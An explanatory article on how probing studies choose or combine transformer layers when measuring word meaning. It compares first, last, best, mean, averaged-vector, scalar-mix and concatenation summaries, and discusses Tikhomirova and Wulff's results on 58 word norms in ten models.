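# Which transformer layer best holds word meaning: first, last, best and averaged layers in probing studies

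## Layers, word vectors and probes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, from BERT, which Google released in 2018, to the systems in today's chatbots. It represents each piece of a text as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and revises that vector in a fixed series of steps called layers. Linguists and psychologists use these vectors to study what a network encodes about words, such as how pleasant "holiday" is or whether "car" is closer to "lorry" than to "road". A network with 24 layers produces 25 vectors for each occurrence of a word, counting the initial one, and some do better than others on such tests. Researchers therefore have to pick one vector, combine several, or report the layer profile, which is the whole curve of scores from the first layer to the last.

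### From text to hidden states

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entry, while a rarer word may be split into several subwords. For example, "unpleasant" in "The smell was unpleasant" might become "un" and "pleasant". The network then looks up each token's embedding in a table. This vector is layer 0, and it is the same for every occurrence of the token. Some models, including BERT and GPT-2, add a second vector that marks the token's position. Neither vector depends on the neighbouring words.

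A stack of blocks comes next, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a small feed-forward network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, and writing h_ℓ for the vector after block ℓ:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here a_ℓ is the contribution of attention and m_ℓ that of the MLP. The vector is therefore a running sum of everything the blocks have contributed up to that point, as described in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about cause and effect. This vector is usually called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. After the last block, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary;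 *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives the formulas. Only the last hidden state is used directly for the prediction.

Encoders and decoders differ in which tokens they can use to update a given token. In an encoder such as BERT, the update of token i draws on every token in the sequence, from 1 to n, while in a decoder such as GPT-2 it draws only on tokens 1 to i (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*). So in "Bank erosion closed the path", an encoder's hidden states for "Bank" can reflect "erosion", but a decoder's cannot at any layer. The same limit applies within a word. If a decoder's tokenizer splits both "unpleasant" and "unharmed" after "un", swapping one word for the other leaves the hidden states of "un" unchanged.

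### Why "layer 12" is ambiguous

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, count the embedding of BERT-base as layer 0 and its twelve blocks as layers 1 to 12. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, describes the same arrangement, with one entry for the embeddings and one for each layer, or 13 for a 12-block model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, leaves out the embedding and numbers the blocks from 0. Vigneaux and colleagues read the vector twice in each block, after attention and after the MLP, and twice before the first block, which gives BERT-base 26 numbered points.

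| Numbering, for a 12-block model | Embedding | After block 1 | After block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulić and colleagues; Hugging Face | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Tsatsos | left out | 0 | 11 |
| Vigneaux and colleagues | 0, then 1 with position added | 3 | 25 |

Vigneaux and colleagues found that the best point for BERT-base was number 16 in their numbering, which is halfway through the eighth block. Unless otherwise stated, the embedding is layer 0 and layer ℓ is the output of block ℓ. Comparing models requires a further step because their depths vary so much. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) studied models with 24 to 64 blocks and divided each layer's number by the total.

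Normalisation causes a less visible mismatch. It rescales a vector so that its coordinates have a standard spread. BERT normalises the running sum after every addition, which keeps the hidden states within bounds. GPT-2 and most later decoders normalise only the copy that goes into attention and the MLP, so the sum can grow. Tsatsos checked the library's code for two decoder families, Llama and Qwen2, and found that the entries for the middle layers hold the raw sum, while the last entry holds the vector after a final normalisation. The last point in a layer profile drawn from those entries is therefore measured on vectors with a different scale from the rest.

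Normalising the vectors before probing probably matters little for most layers. Vigneaux and colleagues trained classifiers to recover sentence structure from GPT-2, and the peak scores were 0.7755 with raw vectors and 0.7741 with normalised ones. A linear method can reproduce most of what normalisation does, except the division by each vector's own spread, which differs from token to token. The gap exceeded 0.015 only in the deepest layers. The result does not settle the question for word meaning, because those are the layers in dispute when judging the last layer, and the study tested only syntax in one small model.

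### What counts as the meaning of a word

In an older sense from linguistics, a "token" is one occurrence of a word, and a "type" is the word itself. Type-level meaning is what "bank" means across its uses, while token-level meaning is what it means in a particular sentence, such as "the bank refused the loan". Earlier static word vectors, such as those of GloVe and fastText, are type-level because each word has one fixed vector. A transformer's hidden states correspond to individual occurrences, so a researcher who wants a type-level vector from a transformer has to build it.

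The two levels are mixed together in the same numbers. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, averaged the hidden states of words such as "walk" separately for each grammatical class and split each average into parts:

M(word, class) = μ + α(word) + β(class) + γ(word, class)

The term μ is the overall mean, α is what "walk" keeps whether it is a noun or a verb, β is what verbs share, and γ is whatever is peculiar to "walk" as a verb. In all six pretrained transformers the team examined, γ was present and grew across layers. Some of it may be a by-product of the arithmetic, because when the team trained small non-linear networks on an artificial language with no such peculiarities, a tiny γ still appeared in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Averaging within a class also removes most of what a particular sentence contributes, so γ captures much less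 than a word's full meaning in a particular sentence. Still, the result makes it hard to think of a word's vector as a fixed core with some context added.

Probing studies also have to separate meaning from form, which here includes spelling and frequency. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, asked whether models group "walk" with "walked" or "walked" with "jumped". A simple classifier could identify the base word from the early layers of English models with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, but it was less accurate in later layers. Spelling alone is mostly enough to identify the base word, so this accuracy does not show that the early layers represent its meaning. Frequency is a more troublesome confound. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, computed how unusual each token's vector was at each layer and found that this was most closely linked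 to word frequency in the lower layers. People also learn common words earlier, find them more familiar and recognise them faster. Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that their measurements do not fully separate these properties, so a good prediction of the age at which children learn a word may partly reflect how common the word is.

### Getting one vector per word

The extraction method is the way a researcher presents the word to the model. Tikhomirova and Wulff define three, and they cover most of the literature:

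- *Isolated*: the word alone, with no context.
- *Template*: the word in a fixed frame, here "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
- *Averaged*: the word in many real sentences, with the mean of the resulting vectors taken at each layer. They used 50 sentences per word from C4, a large collection of web text.

The fixed frame puts the word near the end, which suits decoders because they can then attend to nearly the whole sentence. But it doesn't show which sense of "bank" is meant. Averaging over corpus sentences blends the senses in proportion to how often each appears. Vulić and colleagues took their English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, where "bank" presumably seldom means the side of a river. The choice between a fixed frame and averaging affects both how high the scores are and how they vary across layers.

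When a word is split into several subwords, researchers must also decide how to get a single vector for it. Both of these teams average the subword vectors. Vulić and colleagues leave out the special markers that BERT's tokenizer puts at the start and end of the input, because they found that including them made the word vectors worse. Li and Subramani take only the last subword. The choice is a matter of preference in an encoder, but in a decoder only the last subword's hidden states can depend on the whole word. Averaging over "un" and "pleasant" in a decoder therefore gives half the weight to a vector computed without access to "pleasant".

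### Two ways to score a layer

The first way is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts some property from the hidden states. For word meaning, the properties are usually word norms, which are people's average ratings of words or average response times to them. Raters might judge how concrete a word is, or its valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how activating it is) and dominance (how much control it suggests). Tikhomirova and Wulff drew 58 such properties from psychNorms, a database that pools dozens of studies. Sixteen of the 58 measure word frequency and the variety of contexts a word occurs in, and these are based on counts over text instead of people's responses.

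The usual probe for ratings is ridge regression. It predicts a rating as a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, ŷ = w·h + b, and chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the human rating and λ sets the price of large weights. The penalty is no mere refinement. Tikhomirova and Wulff worked with random sets of 4,000 words, and several of their models have vectors of 5,120 numbers. With more weights than words, an unpenalised sum can generally reproduce any list of ratings exactly, including one made up with dice.

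For the same reason only words outside the training set count. They split the words into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated the whole procedure ten times with new random sets. The score is the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

with both sums over the test words and ȳ the mean rating. A perfect probe gets 1. Guessing the mean every time gets 0, and a probe that has learned noise can do worse than that and go negative.

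The second way involves no training, so it can't overfit. Researchers compute the cosine similarity of two word vectors, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), for many pairs of words and check whether the pairs with high cosines are the ones people rate as similar. Vulić and colleagues did this with Multi-SimLex, a set of 1,888 rated word pairs, and reported Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only how the cosines and the ratings order the pairs.

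Cosine similarity does not reweight coordinates, so a handful of very large ones can outweigh the rest. Li and Subramani recorded values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of one Qwen model, against 30 to 40 in a Llama model. Tsatsos had this problem when he compared directions in two related models, where the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which part of the data he used. A probe can learn to give such coordinates little weight, so the same layer may look poor by cosine and good by probe even if both measurements are correct.

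### Control tasks and selectivity

A high probe score has two possible explanations. The hidden states may present the property in an accessible form, or the probe may have learned the task by itself from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. Their task was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task they gave each word type a random tag, the same at every occurrence, and trained an identical probe on that. Random tags have no linguistic basis, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Then:

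selectivity = score on the true labels − score on the control labels

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could have got nearly all of its score by memorising. This is one of the main reasons researchers prefer linear probes.

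Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. In ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, the first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that the probe uses that information.

One criticism of the method is that it assumes a probe's success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probed network had random weights, so the vectors contribute too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still takes high selectivity to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property, but selectivity is only a difference between two scores, which can't establish that.

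The control works differently with word norms. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), shuffled the target values among the items, and Tikhomirova and Wulff do the same with ratings. Selectivity is then R² on the true ratings minus R² on the shuffled ones. Here each word has a single rating and the test words never occur in training, so memorising doesn't help, and a probe trained on shuffled ratings can only fit noise. The shuffled R² accordingly ran from −0.58 to −0.01, and subtracting a negative number raises the selectivity. If two layers had the same R² of 0.50 but sat at opposite ends of that range, their selectivities would be 0.51 and 1.08, and the layer more prone to fitting noise would score higher. The correction is defensible, since the same weakness presumably lowers that layer's R² on the true ratings as well, but it is wise to look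 at the raw R² too, which Tikhomirova and Wulff also report.

Even after correction, a probe score measures how easily a particular kind of probe can read a property from the vector. For example, if a property holds when exactly one of two coordinates is positive, the vector contains all the information needed to identify it, but no weighted sum of the coordinates can do so. Some early studies took a low score to mean that the information was missing, and Belinkov (2021) quotes two of them in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. Belinkov also points out that a high score does not show that the model uses the property.

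A lower probe score at one layer does not necessarily mean that the layer lacks information about a word, as is clearest when the word is presented alone. If the word has its own token, its embedding at layer 0 already identifies it, and a large enough lookup table could map that vector to every rating the word has received. A linear probe may still do much better at layer 10, because a weighted sum of the vector's values can predict the ratings more directly there.

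## How each layer summary is computed and what question it answers

Few readers want 25 separate scores for every word property, so most papers use a layer summary, a rule that reduces the layer profile to one number or the layers themselves to one vector. Two teams can run the same probe on the same two models and disagree about which model represents valence better only because they used different rules.

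Let S_ℓ be the score of a probe on layer ℓ, L the number of blocks, and S(v) the score of a probe on a vector v built from several layers. Sums run over layers 1 to L, though some studies also count layer 0.

| Summary | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | S_0 or S_1 | How well does a probe do before any block has acted, or after only one? |
| Last layer | S_L | How good is the model's final vector? |
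| Best layer | max S_ℓ | How high can the score go if one may choose the layer? |
| Worst layer | min S_ℓ | How low can it go with an unlucky choice? |
| Mean of the scores | (1/L) Σ S_ℓ | What should one expect from a layer picked at random? |
| Centre of mass | Σ (ℓ/L)(S_ℓ − min S) / Σ (S_ℓ − min S) | How deep in the network do the better scores lie? |
| Averaged vector | S((1/L) Σ h_ℓ) | How good is an equal blend of the layers? |
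| Scalar mix | S(γ Σ s_ℓ h_ℓ) | How good is a blend in proportions learned for the task? |
| Concatenation | S([h_1; h_2; …; h_L]) | How much can a probe read with every layer in view? |

### Scores from single layers

"First layer" can mean layer 0 or layer 1. S_0, the score at layer 0, measures how well a probe does without context, so it is most useful as a baseline. If S_0 is .45 and the best layer scores .55, a probe can get most of that score before any transformer block is applied.

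The last-layer score, S_L, shows the result of using the model's final vector by default, as people often do. It is easy to reproduce because there is no layer to choose, but a model with a low S_L can still score very well two blocks earlier.

The best-layer score suits the question of whether a property is readable anywhere in the network. It is harder to interpret when a paper averages it over several properties. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, reported best-layer scores for six networks on ten tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging. BERT-large averaged 85.07, against 59.94 for GloVe's static vectors. But the best layer of a transformer varied with the task, so 85.07 is an average of ten maxima, and a single layer may not reach it. Suppose layer 1 scores .60 on valence and .40 on concreteness, and layer 2 the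 reverse. The average best-layer score is .60, but each layer averages only .50. Also, when the same data are used to pick the layer and to score it, the maximum includes some luck, which causes selection inflation.

The worst layer's score is seldom interesting by itself, but the gap between it and the best score is a quick measure of how much the choice of layer matters. The mean score across layers is harder to interpret. Nobody picks a layer at random, so the mean is more useful as a measure of how widely a property can be read across the network than as the expected score of a random layer. The mean also depends on which layers are included, so adding a low-scoring layer 0 lowers it even though the model hasn't changed.

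### Two invented models

The following scores are made up. They show how the summaries can disagree about two five-layer models.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Mean | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .30 | .50 | .62 | .55 | .40 | .474 | .66 |
| Model B | .45 | .52 | .54 | .53 | .50 | .508 | .68 |

Model A scores higher on the best layer, .62 to .54, but Model B scores higher on the first, last and worst layers and on the mean. A is the better choice for someone who can pick layer 3 using separate data, and B is better for someone whose software returns only the final vector.

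The centre of mass measures depth, so it has no winner. The version in the table comes from Tikhomirova and Wulff, who apply it to selectivity. For model A, subtracting the lowest score leaves 0, .20, .32, .25 and .10, which add up to .87. Multiplying each by its relative depth (.2, .4, .6, .8 and 1) and adding the results gives .572, and .572/.87 is about .66. Without the subtraction, the two models would score .62 and .61, close to the .60 of a flat profile, and their order would be reversed.

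The subtraction discards the height and sharpness of the curve. Model A's scores span .32 and model B's only .09, but their centres of mass barely differ. The centre of mass is less informative for flatter curves. A profile of .50 at every layer except for .51 at layer 5 has a centre of mass of 1, and moving that extra hundredth to layer 1 lowers it to .2. Noise in the scores could easily cause that shift. When a profile has two peaks, the centre of mass can fall between them. Scores of .60, .30, .30, .30 and .60 give a centre of mass of .6, which is layer 3, one of the layers where the probe scores lowest. It is therefore safest to report a centre of mass with a plot of the curve, or at least with the gap between the best and worst layers.

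### Two things called "averaged layers"

Tikhomirova and Wulff compute their mean over all layers by training a probe on each layer and averaging the scores. Vulić and colleagues instead average the vectors from layer 0 up to some layer n and score the result once. Both methods are reasonable, but their results are not interchangeable.

A small example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose the property to predict is a signal s, and n is noise with the same variance, unrelated to s. Layer 1 holds s + n and layer 2 holds s − n. Half the variance in each layer is signal, so a probe on either one gets an R² of .5, and the mean of the scores is .5. But the average of the vectors is

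½[(s + n) + (s − n)] = s

and a probe on that gets an R² of 1. Now suppose that layer 1 holds s and layer 2 holds −s. A linear probe can use a negative weight as easily as a positive one, so each layer scores 1 and so does the mean of the scores. The averaged vector is zero for every word, and its R² is 0. The score of an averaged vector can thus be higher than the score of every layer in it, or lower than all of them.

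Complete cancellation between neighbouring layers is improbable in a real transformer, because each block adds to a running sum and neighbouring layers share most of that sum. To get from s + n to s − n, block 2 would have to add −2n, and to get from s to −s, it would have to add −2s. The usual case is presumably a milder version of the first example, in which averaging cancels some layer-specific noise. Layers far apart can differ more.

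The term "averaged layers" also doesn't specify which layers are averaged. Some researchers average only the first and last layers to produce vectors for whole sentences, according to the review in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025). A paper that reports "averaged layers" needs to specify which layers it averaged and whether it averaged scores or vectors.

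### Long vectors dominate a plain average

In many decoders, a plain average of the layer vectors looks much more like the late layers than the early ones, even though it weights every layer equally, because hidden states get longer with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that in GPT2-XL, which has 48 blocks, the length grows by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, or about 8 over the whole network. At that rate, the last twelve layers account for 47% of the summed length of all 48 layers, and the first twelve for 10%.

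Vector length is only a rough guide to influence because a linear probe relies on differences between words. If all words share a large component, the probe's constant term absorbs it. Cosine similarity has no constant term, so the shared component fully affects the similarity score.

A simple remedy is to rescale every layer before averaging, either by dividing each vector by its length or by giving each coordinate the same spread across words. The problem should be milder in BERT, whose hidden states stay bounded in size, so a good result for plain averaging in BERT may not hold for a decoder.

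The running sum also shows how the average differs from the last layer. Write u_k = a_k + m_k for everything that block k adds. In a model that keeps the raw sum, the average of layers 1 to L is

(1/L) Σ h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ ((L − k + 1)/L) u_k

where the second sum runs over the blocks. Block 1's contribution is present in every layer, so it keeps its full weight. The last block's contribution is present only in the last layer, so its weight is 1/L. In the last layer itself, all contributions have a weight of 1. Averaging thus turns down the late blocks compared with using the last layer alone, even though the late layers still dominate the average.

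### Learning the proportions

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, let the task decide how much of each layer to use. Their model, ELMo, was built from recurrent networks called LSTMs, but the method works for any network with layers. The combined vector, which later papers call a scalar mix, is

v = γ Σ s_ℓ h_ℓ, with s_ℓ = exp(a_ℓ) / Σ exp(a_j)

The language model stays fixed while training adjusts the classifier that reads v and the numbers a_ℓ, one per layer. The second formula, a softmax, turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The factor γ scales the vector. When the team used only the last layer and left γ out, one task model fell well below its baseline and another failed to train.

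A penalty with strength λ pulls the layer weights towards equality. At λ = 1 the mix is effectively a plain average, while λ = 0.001 lets the weights vary. On a question-answering test, the development-set score was 84.7 with the last layer alone, 85.0 with λ = 1 and 85.2 with λ = 0.001. Because layers can differ in scale, each one was sometimes normalised before mixing.

A scalar mix can put nearly all its weight on one layer, so it should be able to match the best single layer on the training data, though not necessarily on new data. Liu and colleagues found that the mix beat the best single layer on most tasks in transformers, but that in LSTM-based models the first layer alone usually beat the mix. For the original ELMo, the first layer averaged 79.05 and the mix averaged 78.90.

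In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) treated the learned weights as a layer profile and computed their centre of gravity, Σ ℓ s_ℓ. It resembles the centre of mass but uses mixing weights in place of scores, which makes it harder to interpret. The weights are fitted only to the training data, so, as *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) notes, they don't show which layers matter for unseen data. Without normalisation, a weight also depends on scale, because a layer with vectors twice as long needs only half the weight to contribute as much. And if the weights are uniform, the centre of gravity is the middle layer, 12 for BERT-large. To detect that case, Tenney and colleagues also measured how far the weights were from uniform. They were close to uniform for two semantic tasks, one on relations between entities and one on attributes such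 as whether a participant is aware of an event.

The same study has a second measure of depth, based on scores. For each layer ℓ, the team trained a probe on a scalar mix of layers 0 to ℓ and recorded the gain Δ_ℓ over the probe that stopped one layer earlier. The expected layer is then

Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

This summary estimates the depth at which a probe first gets an example right, excluding examples it already gets right at layer 0. In BERT-large, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The team attributes this to probes being able to guess many easy cases early from shallow cues, while hard cases need more depth. Changing the summary therefore moved the apparent location of the information by several layers, even within one study of one model.

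Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2021), in *LMMS Reloaded*, skip the training of weights and calculate them from the layer scores:

w_ℓ = exp(S_ℓ/t) / Σ exp(S_j/t)

The temperature t controls how much extra weight the better layers get. For the invented model A, t = 1 gives weights of .17, .20, .23, .21 and .18, which is nearly a plain average. At t = .1 layer 3 gets .51, and at t = .01 it gets more than .99. Lowering t therefore moves the result from the averaged vector toward the best layer. The team took the scores from a validation set. They recommend t = .005 for choosing among the known senses of a word, and t = .1, which draws on more layers, for matching a word against every sense in the dictionary.

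### Concatenation and its cost

Concatenation puts the layers' vectors end to end, and a linear probe then has separate weights for each layer:

ŷ = Σ w_ℓ·h_ℓ + b

A scalar mix is a restricted version of concatenation in which every layer's weight vector w_ℓ must be a positive multiple of the same w. Averaging also requires the multiples to be equal, and a single-layer probe sets all the w_ℓ but one to zero. Concatenation can therefore use the signal even if its sign is reversed in layer 2, because the probe can reverse its weights for that layer. It can't do worse than the other methods on the training data if there is no penalty on large weights.

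A linear probe on all layers at once has many more weights to fit than a probe on their average. For Qwen3-32B, one of the models that Tikhomirova and Wulff studied, it would have 327,680 weights across the 64 layers, compared with 5,120 for the averaged vector. A scalar mix adds only one weight per layer, plus γ, to the smaller number. Ridge regression can handle the larger number, but each extra coordinate is another chance to fit noise, and the penalty needed to prevent that also shrinks the useful weights.

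Scale also affects ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. A coordinate with ten times the spread of another needs a tenth of the weight for the same effect, so its penalty is a hundredth as large. Unless the researcher standardises the coordinates first, the penalty favours the layers with the largest values, which in many decoders are the late ones.

People usually concatenate only a few layers. *FLERT* (2020), a study of finding names in text, considers concatenating the last four layers as an alternative to averaging all layers. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the BERT model, compared several summaries on a similar task. The F1 scores on the development data were 94.9 for the last layer, 95.6 for the second-to-last, 95.5 for a weighted sum of all twelve, 95.9 for a weighted sum of the last four and 96.1 for the last four concatenated. Concatenation scored highest, but it used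 four times as many numbers as the weighted sum of the same layers to gain 0.2 points. The classifier was a small recurrent network that reads the whole sentence, so the ranking may not hold for a linear probe on a few thousand rated words.

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) compared a concatenation of the embedding and the top layer with a scalar mix of all layers. For BERT-base, the concatenation gives 1,536 numbers per token and the mix gives 768. Although the mix was half the size, it scored 1 to 3 F1 points higher on average in BERT and the first GPT model. The team attributed this to the most relevant information being in the middle layers, which the concatenation left out.

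## The summaries compared on 58 word properties in ten models

In *Where meaning lives* (January 2026), Tikhomirova and Wulff probed 58 word properties at every layer of ten transformers and compared the first, last, best, worst and mean scores. They found that the last layer was never the most selective, that words in context gave higher scores than words alone, and that frequency peaks at earlier layers than valence. The findings for decoders are robust, but in encoders the position of the best layer depends heavily on whether one uses selectivity or raw R².

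### Properties, words and models

The word norms come from psychNorms, which Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) assembled for *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*. They screened 3,056 articles, added norms from existing collections and sorted the resulting 292 norms into 27 categories. They used these to compare static word vectors built from text with vectors built from people's behaviour, such as free associations, and from brain recordings. Text vectors did best overall, with a median R² of .38, but the best behavioural vectors beat the best text vectors by .15 on dominance, .08 on arousal and .07 on valence. The team notes that unreliable norms limit how high R² can go. A model may therefore score lower on one property than on another because the raters agreed less.

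Tikhomirova and Wulff kept the 58 norms with the widest coverage, each available for more than 4,600 words. Sixteen measure frequency and variety of contexts, and 14 measure how quickly or accurately people respond to a word, such as when deciding whether a string of letters is a real word. Thirteen concern the senses and the body, and only six concern emotion, with two sets of ratings each for valence, arousal and dominance. An average over all 58 therefore gives more weight to how common and recognisable a word is than to its emotional meaning.

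The 9,966 words are all English, which the two researchers list as a limitation because languages may express valence or concreteness differently. They chose words covered by as many of the 58 norms as possible. About half are nouns, and the median word ranks 9,201st in a frequency list of 57,214.

The five encoders are BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, DeBERTa-v3-large, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3. Each has 24 blocks, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 304 to 570 million parameters. The five decoders have 24 to 64 blocks, vectors of 2,880 to 5,376 numbers and 14 to 32 billion parameters. Even the smallest decoder is about 25 times the size of the largest encoder, so size could explain a difference between the two groups as easily as architecture could. The models also differ in training, and Tikhomirova and Wulff say they can't cleanly separate its effect from that of architecture.

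They trained a separate ridge probe for every combination of property, layer, model and extraction method, 62,640 in total including the embedding layer. They chose the ridge penalty λ from a range of 1,000 to 10,000 by inner cross-validation within each training set of 3,200 words. However, they picked the best layer by its score on the test words, so that score is somewhat inflated by selection.

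### Five summaries of the same profiles

The table gives selectivity averaged over the 58 properties, with raw R² in brackets. Each word's vector is averaged over 50 sentences. The first five models are decoders and the rest are encoders.

| Model | First | Last | Best | Worst | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .72 (.56) | .69 (.54) | .75 (.59) | .69 (.54) | .72 (.57) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .66 (.50) | .64 (.52) | .69 (.58) | .64 (.50) | .67 (.55) |
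| Mistral Small 24B | .65 (.48) | .65 (.51) | .75 (.59) | .65 (.48) | .72 (.56) |
| Phi-4 | .65 (.49) | .68 (.55) | .74 (.59) | .65 (.49) | .72 (.57) |
| Qwen3-32B | .60 (.47) | .63 (.52) | .73 (.57) | .60 (.47) | .70 (.55) |
| BERT-large | .60 (.46) | .60 (.53) | .64 (.54) | .60 (.46) | .62 (.51) |
| BGE-M3 | .44 (.30) | .58 (.49) | .62 (.52) | .44 (.30) | .58 (.47) |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | .66 (.50) | .62 (.55) | .71 (.57) | .62 (.50) | .67 (.55) |
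| Jina-v3 | .46 (.32) | .55 (.46) | .64 (.53) | .46 (.32) | .60 (.48) |
| RoBERTa-large | .61 (.48) | .61 (.54) | .67 (.56) | .61 (.48) | .65 (.55) |

The last column is a mean of scores, not the score of an averaged vector. The "best" and "worst" columns appear to be the highest and lowest layer scores after averaging over properties. In Mistral, for example, the first, last and worst scores are all .65. Picking the worst layer separately for each property would have given a lower worst score, because some properties do worst in the first layer and others in the last. Mistral's best score of .75 is therefore probably the average score of a single layer, not an average of 58 separate maxima.

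The choice of summary can change which model scores higher. DeBERTa beats Qwen3 by .06 on the first layer but loses by .02 on the best layer and by .03 on the mean. BGE-M3 scores only .44 on its first layer, but its best-layer score is close to BERT's.

In all ten models, the mean is within .04 of the best score, and the worst score equals that of the first or last layer. Scores typically form a broad plateau that drops at one or both ends. Tikhomirova and Wulff similarly report that, with context, selectivity stays at 80 to 90% of its peak through large parts of the network. On these averages, a researcher loses little by picking a layer near the middle, and most of the risk comes from using the first or last layer by default. The width of the plateau varies by model. Tikhomirova and Wulff describe RoBERTa's as broad, while Qwen3 has a sharp peak in the middle and steep drops on both sides.

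### How much context adds

Presenting words in context, by either the template or the averaged method, raised median selectivity by .112 and raw R² by .106, with gains for all 58 properties. Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that a network needs to process context before a linear probe can easily read these properties.

Their first-layer scores suggest a simpler explanation for part of the gain. The next table compares selectivity for isolated words and for words averaged over 50 sentences.

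| Model | First, isolated | First, averaged | Best, isolated | Best, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | .57 | .60 | .59 | .64 |
| BGE-M3 | .43 | .44 | .58 | .62 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | .65 | .66 | .67 | .71 |
| Jina-v3 | .45 | .46 | .62 | .64 |
| RoBERTa-large | .32 | .61 | .52 | .67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .46 | .72 | .67 | .75 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .54 | .66 | .60 | .69 |
| Mistral Small 24B | .39 | .65 | .63 | .75 |
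| Phi-4 | .39 | .65 | .59 | .74 |
| Qwen3-32B | .33 | .60 | .54 | .73 |

Neighbouring words can't affect a vector at layer 0. In the top four models, first-layer scores barely change when the word appears in sentences, which suggests that "first" means layer 0 here. But in the other six models, these scores rise by .12 to .29. If "first" does mean layer 0, something other than context must cause that rise.

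The likely cause is tokenization. Those six models' tokenizers treat a word with a space before it as different from the same word at the start of a text. A word presented alone may therefore get an unusual token or several fragments, while the same word inside a sentence would get one familiar token. The other four models' tokenizers either ignore spaces or add one before the first word.

This could account for much of the gain at the best layer too. Context raises the best score by only .02 to .05 in the four models whose first layer barely changes, compared with .08 to .19 in the other six. RoBERTa is the most informative case because its architecture is nearly the same as BERT's, yet its best score rises by .15 and BERT's by .05. The comparison is imperfect because five of the six are large decoders, and a decoder given a single word has no earlier words to draw on. Still, about .04 seems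 a better guess than .11 for how much context itself adds to an encoder's best score.

Tokenisation may also have shaped the curves. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that isolated words gave sharper profiles with later peaks, as one would expect if the early layers first have to combine the fragments of a word. They rightly warn against inferring where meaning is located from a single extraction method, but the differences between methods may be due as much to spaces, which affect how words are tokenised, as to context.

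In some models, the last layer's score depends much more on context than the best layer's does. DeBERTa's last layer scores .32 for isolated words and .62 for words averaged across sentences, while its best layer scores .67 and .71. A study of isolated words would therefore find a far steeper decline from DeBERTa's best layer to its last than a study of words in sentences would.

The two contextual methods perform similarly. Averaging over 50 sentences gives higher best-layer selectivity than the template in nine models and ties with it in Jina. But its mean best-layer raw R² is only slightly higher, at .564 versus .559, and the template is slightly ahead in Gemma and DeBERTa. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the extra sentences may not be worth the computation in large studies, and the raw scores strengthen that case.

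### The last fifth of the network

The last layer was not the most selective in any of the 580 property-model pairs. If the most selective layer were random in each pair, it would be the last layer in about 19 of them, so this result is unlikely to be chance. The last layer could still be only slightly less selective than the best one, because a layer that ranked second in every pair would also have a count of zero.

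The last fifth of the layers shows the size of the effect better. It contained the best layer in 0.86% of cases for decoders and 7.41% for encoders, where an even spread would give about 20%. These percentages match 5 and 43 cases out of 580 (58 properties × five models × two extraction methods), so they presumably leave out isolated words. Selectivity in these layers averaged .07 below the best layer in decoders and .054 below it in encoders.

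Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the final layers reshape information to predict tokens. They used only linear probes, so they don't conclude that the network has lost any information.

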